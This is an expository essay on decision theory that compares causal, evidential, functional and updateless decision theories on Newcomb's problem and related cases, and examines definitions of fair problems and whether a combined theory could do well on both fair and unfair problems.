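# Can one decision theory do well on both fair and unfair problems?

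## Decision theories and the problems used to compare them

A decision theory is a rule that takes a description of a decision problem and returns the act a rational agent would perform, or a probability for each available act. A problem is fair if the agent's reward depends only on what it chooses, and unfair if the reward depends on how the agent reaches the choice or which theory it follows.

A decision problem consists of the acts available to the agent, the possible outcomes, and whatever determines which outcome follows from each act. The determining factor is usually a state of the world that the agent does not know, such as tomorrow's weather. In the problems discussed here, it is often a predictor who forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs accordingly.

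The standard advice is to maximise expected utility. The agent assigns each outcome a utility, a number that measures how much she wants it. For each available act, she multiplies each outcome's utility by the probability of that outcome if she performs the act, then adds up the products. She picks the act with the highest total.

One act dominates another when it does better in every state. A student in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* is deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that if she is going to pass, studying means giving up some fun for nothing, and that the same holds if she is going to fail, so not studying dominates. Her mistake is to ignore that studying changes her chance of passing. Suppose it raises the chance from 20% to 90%, and she values passing at 1 if she studied and 5 if she did not, and failing at −8 if she studied and −2 if she did not.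 Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

The two standard theories agree about the student, because studying both helps cause a pass and is a sign of one. They disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks them by what they indicate, so an agent asks how good the news would be if she learned she had performed the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Allan Gibbard and William Harper drew this distinction in 1978.

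Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, trace the disagreement to a more basic puzzle. A deterministic agent will take exactly one act, so ranking its options requires an account of how the world would look if it took an act it will not in fact take. The rival theories amount to different accounts of this. Soares and Fallenstein treat a decision theory as an ideal standard. Nobody could run the full procedure, but writing it down would define exactly what "the best available act" means.

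### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case on which CDT and EDT disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. This version comes from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). An agent stands before a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast the choice and left. She put $1,000,000 in box B if she forecast one-boxing and nothing if she forecast two-boxing.

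| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent starts from the fact that nothing she does now can alter the contents of box B. Let p be the probability that the box is full. Because her act has no influence on the box, she uses the same p for both acts:

- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000.
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which comes to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

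Two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 whatever the value of p, so the CDT agent takes both boxes.

An EDT agent lets the probability vary with the act, since the act is strong evidence about the forecast. If she one-boxes, box B is full with probability 0.99. If she two-boxes, it is full with probability 0.01:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

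She takes only box B. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

Philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about whether to take one box or both, and each side has a simple argument that the other finds hard to answer. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, while nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. Two-boxers ask the agent to imagine a friend who can see inside box B and wants her to end up with as much money as possible. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether box B is full or empty. The agent knows this before she hears the advice, so it is odd for her to act against it.

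EDT agents get rich in Newcomb's problem, but they do worse than CDT agents in the smoking lesion, a later case that Yudkowsky and Soares set beside it. In an imaginary world, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, nearly always, a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An EDT agent who enjoys smoking gives it up because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. She loses the pleasure without lowering her risk of cancer. A CDT agent smokes and is better off. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that if every EDT agent refrains, smoking is no longer correlated with the lesion among EDT agents, and the evidence that led them to refrain disappears.

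A second case avoids this trouble. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter explaining the scheme only if either the house is sound and she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or the house is infested and she will refuse. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, since paying would be a sure sign that the house is sound. But paying doesn't change whether the house has termites, so a homeowner who refuses has the same chance of an infestation and never pays the $1,000.

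So EDT's followers collect more in Newcomb's problem, and CDT's collect more in the other two. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a person could in principle do better than either theory by switching judiciously between them. They count this against both theories and look for one rule that makes switching unnecessary.

### Theories that treat a choice as the output of a procedure

Their own candidate, functional decision theory (FDT), is one of three related theories. Yudkowsky had earlier developed timeless decision theory (TDT). LessWrong's *Timeless Decision Theory* gives its slogan as the idea that agents should decide as if they were determining the output of the abstract computation that they implement. Wei Dai responded with updateless decision theory (UDT), first described in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). In UDT, the agent is an algorithm that has access to its own source code,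 receives its memories and sensory data as an input string, and has to choose an output string. An FDT agent asks which output of her decision function, the fixed mathematical function that her reasoning computes, would lead to the best outcome.

All three treat a choice as the output of a procedure that someone else may also be following. Two working calculators will give the same answer to 6,288 + 1,048, though neither affects the other. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has in effect already run the agent's procedure. An agent who imagines her procedure returning "two-box" must therefore imagine the forecast changing too, though she does not suppose that her act affects the past. Like the EDT agent, she compares $990,000 for taking one box with $11,000 for taking both, and takes one.

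FDT agrees with EDT only in part, because neither a lesion nor a colony of termites computes anything about the agent. An FDT agent therefore smokes in the smoking lesion problem and refuses to pay the letter-writer in XOR blackmail.

A function that returns "one-box" on a given input does so by mathematical necessity, but FDT requires the agent to reason about what would follow if the function returned something else. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory theory of such reasoning. Their formal version of FDT assumes that a map of what depends on the function's output is already available, and they describe working out how to construct that map as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

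### Acts and policies

In Newcomb's problem, the agent sees nothing relevant to the forecast before she chooses. In problems where she does see something relevant, it can matter whether a theory evaluates acts or policies. An act is what the agent does in the situation she is in. A policy assigns an act to every observation she might make.

The philosopher Gary Drescher's transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem shows the difference. Both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether box B is full before she chooses. The predictor put the $1,000,000 in box B only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A on seeing both boxes full.

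Suppose the agent sees two full boxes. A CDT agent compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both. This time an EDT agent does the same. In the original problem her choice was evidence about the contents of box B, but now she can see the contents, so her choice is no further evidence about them. A predictor can foresee this, so followers of either theory will almost always find box B empty.

The result changes when we compare whole policies, evaluated before the agent looks. There are four policies, and these are their expected payoffs when the predictor is right 99% of the time:

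| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only B | Take only B | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only B | $10,010 |

In the first row, for example, the predictor is right in 99 cases out of 100, and the agent sees a full box and leaves with $1,000,000. In the remaining case, the agent sees an empty box and takes both boxes for $1,000. The average payoff is therefore 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

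UDT evaluates policies. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best agent as the one whose policy is best according to the beliefs she held before observing anything. She chooses the plan in the top row and carries it out, even when she sees a full box B and a spare $1,000. FDT gives the same answer here. The formula Yudkowsky and Soares give ranges over acts, with a separate variable for the function's output on each possible observation, though they say in a footnote that they prefer a version ranging over policies.

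Soares and Fallenstein give a general argument for choosing policies: an agent who does so can always pick the policy of updating on everything she sees, while an agent who updates first can't always act as the best policy would. Judged from before the observation, choosing policies can therefore only help. Someone who already sees the million may reply that she no longer has to judge from that point, and most decision theorists favour taking both boxes here.

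Yudkowsky and Soares counter that intuition with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver who is very good at detecting lies finds a traveller dying in the desert, and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. Once she is safe, the traveller gains nothing by paying. Many people still think she should pay, yet the case has the same structure as the transparent boxes, with rescue in place of the million. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that CDT and EDT agents, if warned in advance, would bind themselves to leave box A behind, and that an EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in the boxes.

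### Comparing theories by the payoffs of their followers

A theory is optimal on a problem when an agent who follows it gets the best payoff any agent could get on that problem, or the best expected payoff if chance is involved. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is 99% accurate, the best expected payoff is $990,000, and theories that lead to one-boxing are optimal. With transparent boxes, the best expected payoff is $990,010.

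The definition compares agents, and the predictor's forecast may differ from one agent to the next. The benchmark is therefore not $1,001,000, the largest possible payoff, because a two-boxer receives that sum only when the predictor has made a mistake about her. Defenders of CDT instead compare two acts by the same agent. They hold the contents of the boxes fixed and ask which act would leave her richer, and taking both boxes always does. Calling one-boxing optimal under this definition therefore does not imply that it is rational.

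Much of the argument between these theories is nonetheless about payoffs. Yudkowsky and Soares judge an agent by the average utility we should expect her to get if she faced the same dilemma repeatedly. They think it would be strange if we had to hide the correct theory of rationality from people we love for fear that following it would leave them worse off. A critic replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that taking both boxes in the transparent-box case is rational, even though those who do so usually leave with $1,000. Defenders of CDT usually make a similar argument, that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality and so the one-boxers' wealth doesn't show that they reasoned well.

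Whether that defence succeeds depends on what the predictor rewards. She could give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT and nothing to anyone else, whichever boxes they take. EDT's followers would then get far more money, but that would be no reason to think their choices were better. To use payoffs as evidence for a theory, we first need a way to distinguish unfair problems like this one from fair problems, which pay agents only for what they do or would do.

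## What makes a decision problem fair or unfair

Yudkowsky's *Fair problem class* gives an example of an unfair problem. An examiner offers an agent two options, X and Y. If the agent picks X because it comes first in the alphabet, the examiner pays her $10. If she picks X for any other reason, such as wanting the money, she gets nothing. An agent who always follows the alphabet and an agent who wants $10 will both pick X, yet the examiner pays only the first. A fair examiner would pay $10 for X and nothing for Y, whatever the agent's reason, so the alphabetical agent would still get $10, and so would any agent who could work out that X pays more.

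*Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky's 2010 paper, describes a harsher version. Box A holds $1,000 and box B holds $2,000, and a being who can read thoughts will kill the agent's daughter unless the agent picks a box by alphabetical order. If she takes box A because she has worked out that this will save her daughter, she has still chosen by weighing consequences, and the daughter dies. An agent who could rewrite her own decision procedure beforehand would add an exception for this one occasion. Yudkowsky doesn't think this counts against weighing consequences, because he sees the being as prejudiced in favour of a different procedure.

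In the same paper, he calls a dilemma fair if doing worse on it than other agents reflects poorly on an agent's rationality. He also requires that she do worse in the long run, so that one lost bet doesn't count, and that she can foresee it. This explains what the word is for, but it can't settle a dispute, because people who disagree about which choice is rational will also disagree about which failures reflect poorly on an agent's rationality. They need a definition they can apply to a problem's description without first agreeing on the right choice.

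### Acts, decisions and policies

Under the narrowest definition of a fair problem, the payoff can depend on the agent's actions but on nothing else about her. Yudkowsky calls such problems action-determined. The payoff can depend on "an action the agent has already actually taken", but not on how she reasons or what she is likely to do next. Examples include choosing between two prizes with known values and dealing with a stranger who judges the agent only on her past actions.

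Yudkowsky criticizes CDT but accepts that no theory can beat it on action-determined problems. In these problems, everything that depends on the agent's choice is a later effect of that choice, and a CDT agent takes those effects into account. Newcomb's problem is not action-determined, because the predictor fills box B or leaves it empty before the agent acts.

A broader definition lets the payoff depend on predictions of the act as well as the act itself. Yudkowsky calls problems that meet this definition decision-determined. When describing each step of such a problem, he writes, "you cannot refer to any property of an agent except the decision-type", meaning the sort of choice she makes when she faces a given decision. A description of Newcomb's problem refers to the agent's decision-type twice, when the predictor fills the box and when she takes one box or both. It never refers to her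 genes or the theory she follows, so two agents who choose alike have the same prospects. Work on this question in provability logic uses a similar condition called extensionality.

Whether a problem is decision-determined depends on how its payoffs come about, and a record of past payoffs can mislead. Yudkowsky gives an example with two vaccines. Vaccine A has made everyone who took it ill for a week. Vaccine B makes people with genotype GA ill for a month and people with genotype GB ill for only a day, but nobody with GB has happened to take it yet, so everyone who has taken it was ill for a month. This record makes it look as if the choice of vaccine alone determines how long the illness lasts. The problem is not decision-determined, because the outcome also depends on genotype, and a person who knows she has GB would be foolish to choose vaccine A because of the record.

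The record of outcomes can also make a fair problem look unfair. If Newcomb's predictor errs 1% of the time, about one in a hundred one-boxers finds an empty box and receives less than others who made the same choice. The problem is still decision-determined, because every one-boxer had the same 99% chance of a full box.

In a fair problem, the predictor's error rate has to be the same for all agents, however they decide. Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem fails this test because he specifies in a footnote that the predictor leaves box B empty if she predicts that the agent will toss a coin. An agent who takes only box B because of a coin toss then does worse than one who reasons her way to the same choice. Yudkowsky's version and most later ones drop the footnote.

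He also describes an agent, Gloria, who knows how each decision-type maps onto payoffs or chances of payoffs. In a decision-determined problem, this map is the same for everybody. Gloria picks the decision with the highest expected payoff, so she always has the decision-type she would want. No other agent can systematically outdo her on these problems, just as none can outdo a CDT agent on action-determined ones. Choosing between the two definitions therefore comes close to choosing between one-boxing and two-boxing.

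Yudkowsky adds the restriction that the description may refer only to decisions that the agent definitely faces at some point in the problem. In Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, which has transparent boxes, an agent who would take two full boxes will probably never see them both full, so she may never face the decision that the predictor forecast. Read strictly, the restriction excludes this problem. But later in the same paper, Yudkowsky defends leaving the $1,000 behind in a transparent-box case, which suggests that he did not think such cases unfair in the way the alphabetical examiner is.

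A definition in terms of policies avoids the difficulty. In *Fair problem class*, Yudkowsky requires that agents' payoffs "depend only on their choices and policies, not directly on their algorithm". A policy includes what the agent would do if she saw a full box, even if she never sees one. Two agents with the same policy have the same prospects in the transparent-box problem, so the problem is fair.

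The scope of an agent's policy is less clear. Suppose a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, without ever presenting them with the boxes. If a policy covers every problem an agent might meet, this payment depends only on the agent's policy. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the case unfair because it penalises an agent in one problem for what she would do in another. They call a problem fair if the agent has no false beliefs about it and her payoff "depends only on the agent's behavior in the dilemma at hand".

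"Behavior" here has to include what the agent would do in situations that never arise. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a draft of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, quotes a fuller wording in his review, *On Functional Decision Theory*: "actual and counterfactual behavior". One of their cases shows why this matters. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within a day. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. If she predicts perfectly, an agent who would refuse is never blackmailed, because of how the agent would respond to a threat she never receives.

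In another case, the prediction is about the agent's attitude rather than its behaviour. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if she expects the agent to consciously endorse one-boxing, whatever the agent then does. An agent who endorses one-boxing but takes both boxes after misunderstanding the instructions gets $1,001,000. An agent who takes only box B out of habit, without endorsing anything, gets nothing.

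The endorsement does not count as a decision in Yudkowsky's sense, so it does not make the problem decision-determined. He explains in a footnote to the 2010 paper that by decision-type he means what the agent ends up doing, excluding any resolutions she makes along the way. He recalls a rabbi who avoided a red light by driving through a petrol station, and who held that this was acceptable so long as he had meant to buy petrol when he turned in. Yudkowsky's predictor does not accept this kind of reasoning.

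The table applies the four definitions to these cases, taking "whole policy" to cover every problem the agent might meet.

| Problem | Act only | Decisions the agent definitely faces | Whole policy | Behaviour in the dilemma at hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 for X, nothing for Y | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Newcomb's problem, perfect predictor | Unfair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Newcomb's problem, 1% error for everyone | Unfair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
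| Transparent boxes | Unfair | Unfair, read strictly | Fair | Fair |
| Alphabetical examiner | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
| Predictor who rewards endorsement | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
| Payment for what the agent would do in another problem | Unfair | Unfair | Fair | Unfair |

In a fair problem, an agent can collect the reward whatever her motives, if she behaves the right way. A small change to the alphabetical examiner's rule would make the problem fair under the policy definition. Suppose the examiner pays everyone who picks X and would have picked the other option if the labels had been swapped. That is a strange policy for an agent to follow, but a money-seeker who knew the rule could adopt it and collect.

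Under Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, the answer would depend on whether the choice with swapped labels belongs to the same dilemma. They give no rule for deciding when two choices belong to the same dilemma, and they acknowledge that fairness still lacks a satisfactory formal definition.

### Whether Newcomb's problem rewards a kind of agent

Causal theorists complain that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky quotes Gibbard and Harper's version of the complaint, which is that if a good predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". On this view, the predictor is offering a bribe, much as if she paid people to believe that the sky is green. A CDT agent can add that the same trick works against any theory, since she can always describe a predictor who punishes those who follow it.

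Yudkowsky answers that everyone should take both boxes with a predictor of that kind, including followers of the hated theory, because the contents of box B have nothing to do with what the agent picks.

In Newcomb's problem, the only thing about an agent that affects her payoff is which boxes she takes. The predictor treats her the same whether she takes one box because EDT recommends it or because she resolved to last week. Even a CDT agent gets the million if she has bound herself in advance to take only box B. No justification will help an agent who takes both boxes. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, "Newcomb's predictor doesn't punish rational agents; she punishes two-boxers," though they add that the agent must one-box predictably.

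This reply shows that the predictor has no list of favoured theories. Causal theorists can agree and still say the comparison is unfair, because one-boxers and two-boxers don't have the same options. The philosopher James Joyce illustrates this in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) with two characters, Irene, who is rich and the type who leaves the $1,000, and Rachel, who takes it and isn't rich. Rachel admits she would have been better off as Irene's type. But since she is not that type, $1,000 was the most she was going to get, so she was right to take it. When she wishes she were like Irene, she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

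Yudkowsky answers that Rachel's wish is an odd sort of envy. She wants only to leave the $1,000 as Irene does, not to have Irene's genes or reasons. Someone of genotype GA who envies people of genotype GB wants something that no choice would give her, whereas Rachel only wants to be someone who chooses differently.

Rachel can answer this too, because by the time she chooses, she can no more get the million than change her genotype. The two sides agree on every fact about the problem, including who gets rich, but disagree about whether to treat an accurate forecast of the agent's choice as part of what she does or part of the circumstances in which she does it.

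Schwarz finds the same disagreement in Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, over the words "depends only on". If they mean that the agent's behaviour is evidence of the outcome, then EDT will often do better than FDT by that standard, and followers of EDT will call it the right one. If they mean that the outcome would have been different had she behaved differently, causal theorists will accept the standard but deny that Newcomb's problem meets it, because what the agent gets also depends on what is in the opaque box, which is entirely outside her control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better over the long run in many fair problems, though not in all. He thinks that reading is tailored to FDT and says no independent criterion is available.

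This complaint applies less to Yudkowsky's 2010 wording, because a follower of any theory can read the description of a problem and check whether it mentions anything about the agent besides her decision-type. The check doesn't give a causal theorist a reason to care about results on such problems, and Yudkowsky admits that he has not shown CDT to be irrational. He claims only that CDT agents who expect to face decision-determined problems will wish they were Gloria, unless they value following CDT for its own sake. Other attempts to separate fair problems from unfair ones look at what a single program could win, what an agent could learn from experience, or how closely a problem resembles situations people really meet.

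Yudkowsky also considers a more general objection about the purpose of deciding. An agent deliberates to find the act with the best effects. If someone else reacts to how she is going to decide, her deliberation has an extra effect that it was never meant to have, and odd agents then unsurprisingly do well.

His answer is Parfit's stranded traveller. Suppose a rescue costs the driver $20 in food and petrol, and the traveller promises him $100. A selfish driver profits only from travellers who will pay, so he tries to tell them apart from those who won't. The driver has no opinion about rationality and no wish to reward irrationality. He cares what the traveller will do because he wants to make a profit, so the extra effect of her deliberation is not an arbitrary addition to the problem.

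The example also shows how easily a problem can fall outside these classes. If a blush influences the driver even slightly, the traveller's prospects no longer depend only on what she has already done, so the problem is not action-determined. But some people blush more readily than others, and some sincerely expect to pay and then don't. The driver may treat two travellers differently even though both would pay, so the problem is not strictly decision-determined either. Yudkowsky calls it "decision-contaminated". He says Gloria would shrug and answer that her method doesn't apply.

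### Fair environments and fair problems

When a problem includes other people who make their own choices, the rule that turns acts into payoffs is only part of the problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two prisoners separately. In Schwarz's version, each gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. The sentences depend only on the two acts. A rule like this, which determines everyone's payoffs from their acts alone, is a fair environment.

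A fair environment can still contain an unfair problem. Suppose the other prisoner is a good predictor, and stays silent only if the agent has blue eyes and she expects the agent to stay silent. A blue-eyed agent can get one year by staying silent. A brown-eyed agent who stays silent gets ten years, so the best she can do is confess and serve five. The police treat both agents alike, so the unfairness comes entirely from the other prisoner.

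An obvious remedy is to require that other players respond only to the agent's behaviour, but it is hard to say which behaviour should count. For example, a prudent player might stay silent only if she expects the agent to stay silent with her and to confess against someone who always confesses. She adds the second condition because she intends to exploit people who stay silent with everyone. That condition concerns what the agent would do in a different game, so the problem is unfair if "the dilemma at hand" is read strictly. Yet any agent could meet both conditions by behaving in the right way, whatever the agent's eye colour or decision theory.

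Another player might stay silent only with people who would stay silent with the prisoner who favours blue eyes. She too responds only to behaviour. But a sensible brown-eyed agent would confess when paired with that prisoner, since staying silent would get her ten years in prison. So this player favours blue-eyed people without looking at anyone's eyes. A definition that allowed players to respond to behaviour in any other game would count this problem as fair.

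To separate these two cases, the definition also has to apply to the other games. A problem would be fair if its environment and every other player in it are fair. A player would be fair if her choice depends only on what she expects agents to do in fair problems. The prudent player passes this test, because someone who always confesses treats everybody alike. The player who asks about behaviour towards the prisoner who favours blue eyes fails it.

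This definition refers to itself, so it needs a starting point. One could rank players by complexity and let each reason only about games whose other players rank below her. That would probably exclude too much, including cases where two equally capable players try to predict each other. The word "expects" also leaves a loophole, because a player could assume that brown-eyed people always confess, and her prejudice would then affect her forecasts.

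People are not fair players in this sense, though they come closer than it may seem. They often care about someone's reasons because they want to know her policy. A woman who keeps a promise only because others are watching will probably break the next one when nobody is, and a friend who asks why she kept it may be trying to find out what she would do then. But people can also care about what lies behind behaviour when the behaviour would be the same in every situation. Many would treat a being with feelings differently from one that behaved identically but felt nothing. Anyone whose payoff depends on such reactions faces an unfair problem under every definition in the table.

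## The argument that a combined theory must exist

In January 2019, Chris Leong asked on the forum LessWrong whether Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP) is a fair problem. ASP is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor can reliably forecast only agents with simple enough algorithms, so how an agent computes can affect what she gets. Leong roughly defined a fair problem as one belonging to a class of problems in which an agent should be able to get the best result every time.

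Wei Dai, who had proposed UDT ten years earlier, saw no reason to define a class of fair problems that excludes ASP. Dai thought a theory might be able to handle ASP well without doing worse on other problems. Leong's intuition was that doing well on problems like ASP means doing poorly on others.

Dai then argued that if one theory does well on ASP-like problems and badly on the rest, and a second does the reverse, we can build a third theory that works out which kind of problem it faces and uses whichever of the two suits that kind. The third theory would do well on both kinds, so such a theory "ought to exist". Dai added that even if Leong's intuition was right, it would be more useful to look for the theory with the best trade-offs on the problems we expect to face.

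Dai called the construction a "meta decision theory". Philosophers also use that phrase for weighing the verdicts of several theories by how likely each theory is to be right, so "combined theory" is a clearer name for a rule that classifies the problem and then applies a single component theory.

Leong did not reject the argument, but replied that defining classes of fair problems had still been worthwhile, since one such class had led to CDT and another to TDT. Leong added that a draft in progress already did much the same thing as Dai's construction. The draft allowed some payments for an agent's internal workings to count as fair. Leong published it on 30 January 2019 as *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*.

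### Four premises and two conclusions

Dai's argument takes only a few sentences, but it needs four premises:

1. Each kind of problem has a theory that does well on it.
2. The agent can tell which kind of problem she faces.
3. An agent who does what the suitable theory would do earns what a follower of that theory would earn.
4. No problem of either kind responds to the combined theory itself.

Dai supposes the first premise and mentions the second in passing. The other two premises are easy to overlook because they hold in most textbook problems, where a table lists the payoff for each act but not who performs it.

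If the agent faces a problem that suits A, one of the two components, she recognises it and consults A (premise 2). She then earns what a follower of A would have earned (premise 3), which is a good result (premise 1). The same reasoning applies to the other component, B. Premise 4 keeps the list of problems fixed. Without it, someone who knows how the combined theory chooses could add a new problem that penalises exactly that choice, and both A and B might do badly on it.

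This reasoning supports the weak conclusion that the combined theory does as well as the better of its two components on every problem on a given list. The conclusion that it is optimal on every fair and unfair problem would be much stronger. Dai claimed only that the theory would do well on both kinds, and had ASP-like problems in mind rather than every conceivable unfair problem.

The strong conclusion requires a component that is optimal on all unfair problems, and there isn't one. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, an essay in defence of FDT, gives the example of two mind readers. One puts $1,000,000 in a box only for users of CDT, and the other does so only for users of FDT, so a user of either theory misses one of the payments.

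A defender of the strong conclusion could group the unfair problems by the theory they favour and use that theory as the component for each group. CDT would be the component for problems that favour CDT, FDT for problems that favour FDT, and so on. Premise 1 then becomes almost trivial, because every problem has some agent that does best on it. But premise 3 now has to hold in cases where the mind reader pays the component for being a particular theory.

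### Doing what another theory would do

Suppose an agent follows a combined theory under which she uses FDT for fair problems and picks alphabetically when she meets the alphabetical examiner. She recognises Newcomb's problem, consults FDT and takes only box B. Premise 3 holds here because the predictor responds only to which boxes she will take. She can therefore expect $990,000, as an FDT agent can. If she had consulted CDT, she would have taken both boxes and could have expected $11,000, as a CDT agent can.

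Next she meets the examiner, who pays $10 for picking X only if the agent picks it because it comes first alphabetically. She recognises the examiner, so she applies her alphabetical rule and picks X. The rule depends only on alphabetical order, but she used it because she wanted the $10. Whether she gets paid depends on whether the examiner checks only the rule or also her reason for using it.

| What the examiner checks | Money-seeker who picks X | Alphabetical agent who picks X | Combined agent who picks X |
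|---|---|---|---|
| Only which option the agent picked | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| The rule that returned the final answer | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| The agent's whole procedure | $0 | $10 | $0 |

In the top row, the problem is fair. The combined agent gets the money, but so does everyone else who picks X, so she didn't need an alphabetical rule to win. In the bottom row, the problem is unfair. The combined agent gets nothing because the examiner reads her procedure and doesn't favour agents who weigh payoffs and use an alphabetical rule only in special cases.

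This is a dilemma for anyone who hopes to win unfair problems by copying another theory's acts. If the reward depends on the act, the combined theory gets it, but so would a good theory for fair problems. The combined theory misses out if the reward depends on the whole procedure, because it is the wrong procedure whichever act it returns. The mind reader who favours CDT is an extreme case. As the essay points out, that problem doesn't even need a second box, because the agent has nothing to choose, so a combined agent has no act to copy.

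The exception is the middle row, where the combined agent collects the full $10 on an unfair problem because she shares the one internal feature that the examiner cares about.

How the agent classifies her problem can decide whether she shares the feature. In the case of the being who demands an alphabetical choice and threatens the agent's daughter, the agent could carry a program that maximises expected utility except between seven and eight on a particular morning, when it takes the alphabetically first of two labelled boxes. That program is a small combined theory. It identifies the problem by the clock and the labels and doesn't calculate consequences while choosing, so it meets the being's demand. Another program might identify the problem by calculating what would happen to the daughter after each choice. It would choose the same box, but the daughter would die because the program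 had calculated the consequences.

*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* contains a more natural example. A program must output A or B, and it is classed as short or long by its running time. The reward depends on both the output and the class, so two programs that output A can get different rewards. Leong still calls the problem fair in a limited sense, provided that some program can calculate the rewards for all four combinations and then either answer immediately or keep running first. Such a program can get the highest reward.

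Leong adds the qualification that code for handling more situations takes longer to run, which matters a good deal for combined theories. Suppose a program counts as short if it answers within 100 steps, and a simple component that always outputs A takes 10. The combined program also has to recognise the problem, which takes 20 steps for each kind it knows about. With three kinds, it answers after 70 steps and still counts as short. With five kinds, it takes 110 steps and loses a reward that the simple component alone would have won.

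So a combined theory that handles one list of problems may stop working when the list grows, even if nobody designs the new problems to make it fail. Leong notes that a program in this position may also have to skip checking its calculations, and suggests measuring fairness by degree, according to how much extra processing a program can do before it must answer. The difficulty disappears when the largest reward goes to long programs, since a program can always wait.

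The difference between running long and running short holds more generally. A combined theory contains its component as one part among others, so it can share features that come from having that part, such as returning an answer from an alphabetical rule, but not features that come from having no other parts, such as being a very short program or never weighing payoffs. Many unfair problems reward the second kind of feature, because a mind reader who wants to favour one theory will usually want to exclude agents who merely consult it.

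### Telling the problems apart

Premise 2 is easy to accept if a decision theory's input is always a full and accurate description of the problem, because that description shows whether the payoff depends on anything besides the agent's behaviour. But an agent in the world has to classify her problem from what she sees, and two problems can look exactly alike.

A comment on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* gives a minimal example. Someone tells the agent that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing. In one version this is true, and in the other the payoffs are swapped. CDT, EDT and FDT all pick A, which earns $10 in the first version and nothing in the second. A theory that always picks the option CDT would reject earns nothing in the first and $10 in the second.

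An agent who follows a combined theory can't get $10 in both versions, because she is told the same thing in each and so puts both in the same class. If she tosses a coin, she expects $5 in each. If she thinks the speaker is honest with probability 0.9, her best choice is A, which is worth $9 on average but still gets her nothing in the dishonest version. The trouble comes from asking for the best result on each problem when the agent doesn't know which one she is in. Unfairness isn't the cause, since both versions pay everyone the same for the same choice.

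The essay describes a subtler pair in which the agent who collects the money knows perfectly well which problem she faces. In "Newcomb's Revenge", a character called Omicron lets her take or leave $1,000, and adds $1,000,000 if he has found, by simulating her, that she would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In "Newcomb's Apology", the extra million goes to an agent who would take only one. She may as well take the $1,000 in either case, which gives these payoffs:

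| What the agent would do in Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge | Newcomb's Apology |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose a combined theory applies CDT in Newcomb's Revenge and FDT in ordinary Newcomb's problems. An agent who follows it recognises Omicron, consults CDT and takes the $1,000, as a CDT agent would. But she leaves with only $1,000, while a CDT agent leaves with $1,001,000, because Omicron's simulated copy of her saw what looked like an ordinary Newcomb's problem, consulted FDT and took one box. The million depended on how the copy classified its problem, so the real agent classified hers too late to get it.

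She could instead arrange to take both boxes whenever she seems to face Newcomb's problem. She would win the million from Omicron but lose it in Newcomb's Apology and in every genuine Newcomb's problem. No deterministic agent can get the best payoff on the whole set. This counts against the strong conclusion even though both hosts look only at how the agent behaves, or would behave, in some problem.

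The essay responds by restricting the problems to those in which the agent knows everything about her situation beforehand, including what kinds of simulation she might be in. An FDT agent who knows that Newcomb's Revenge is the only game being played works out that she and her copy should both take the $1,000, and leaves with $1,001,000. One commenter objects that if the copy knows enough to answer differently when the real agent is facing Omicron, it can infer that it is probably a copy. The simulation then fails at its purpose, which is to show what the agent would do in a real Newcomb's problem.

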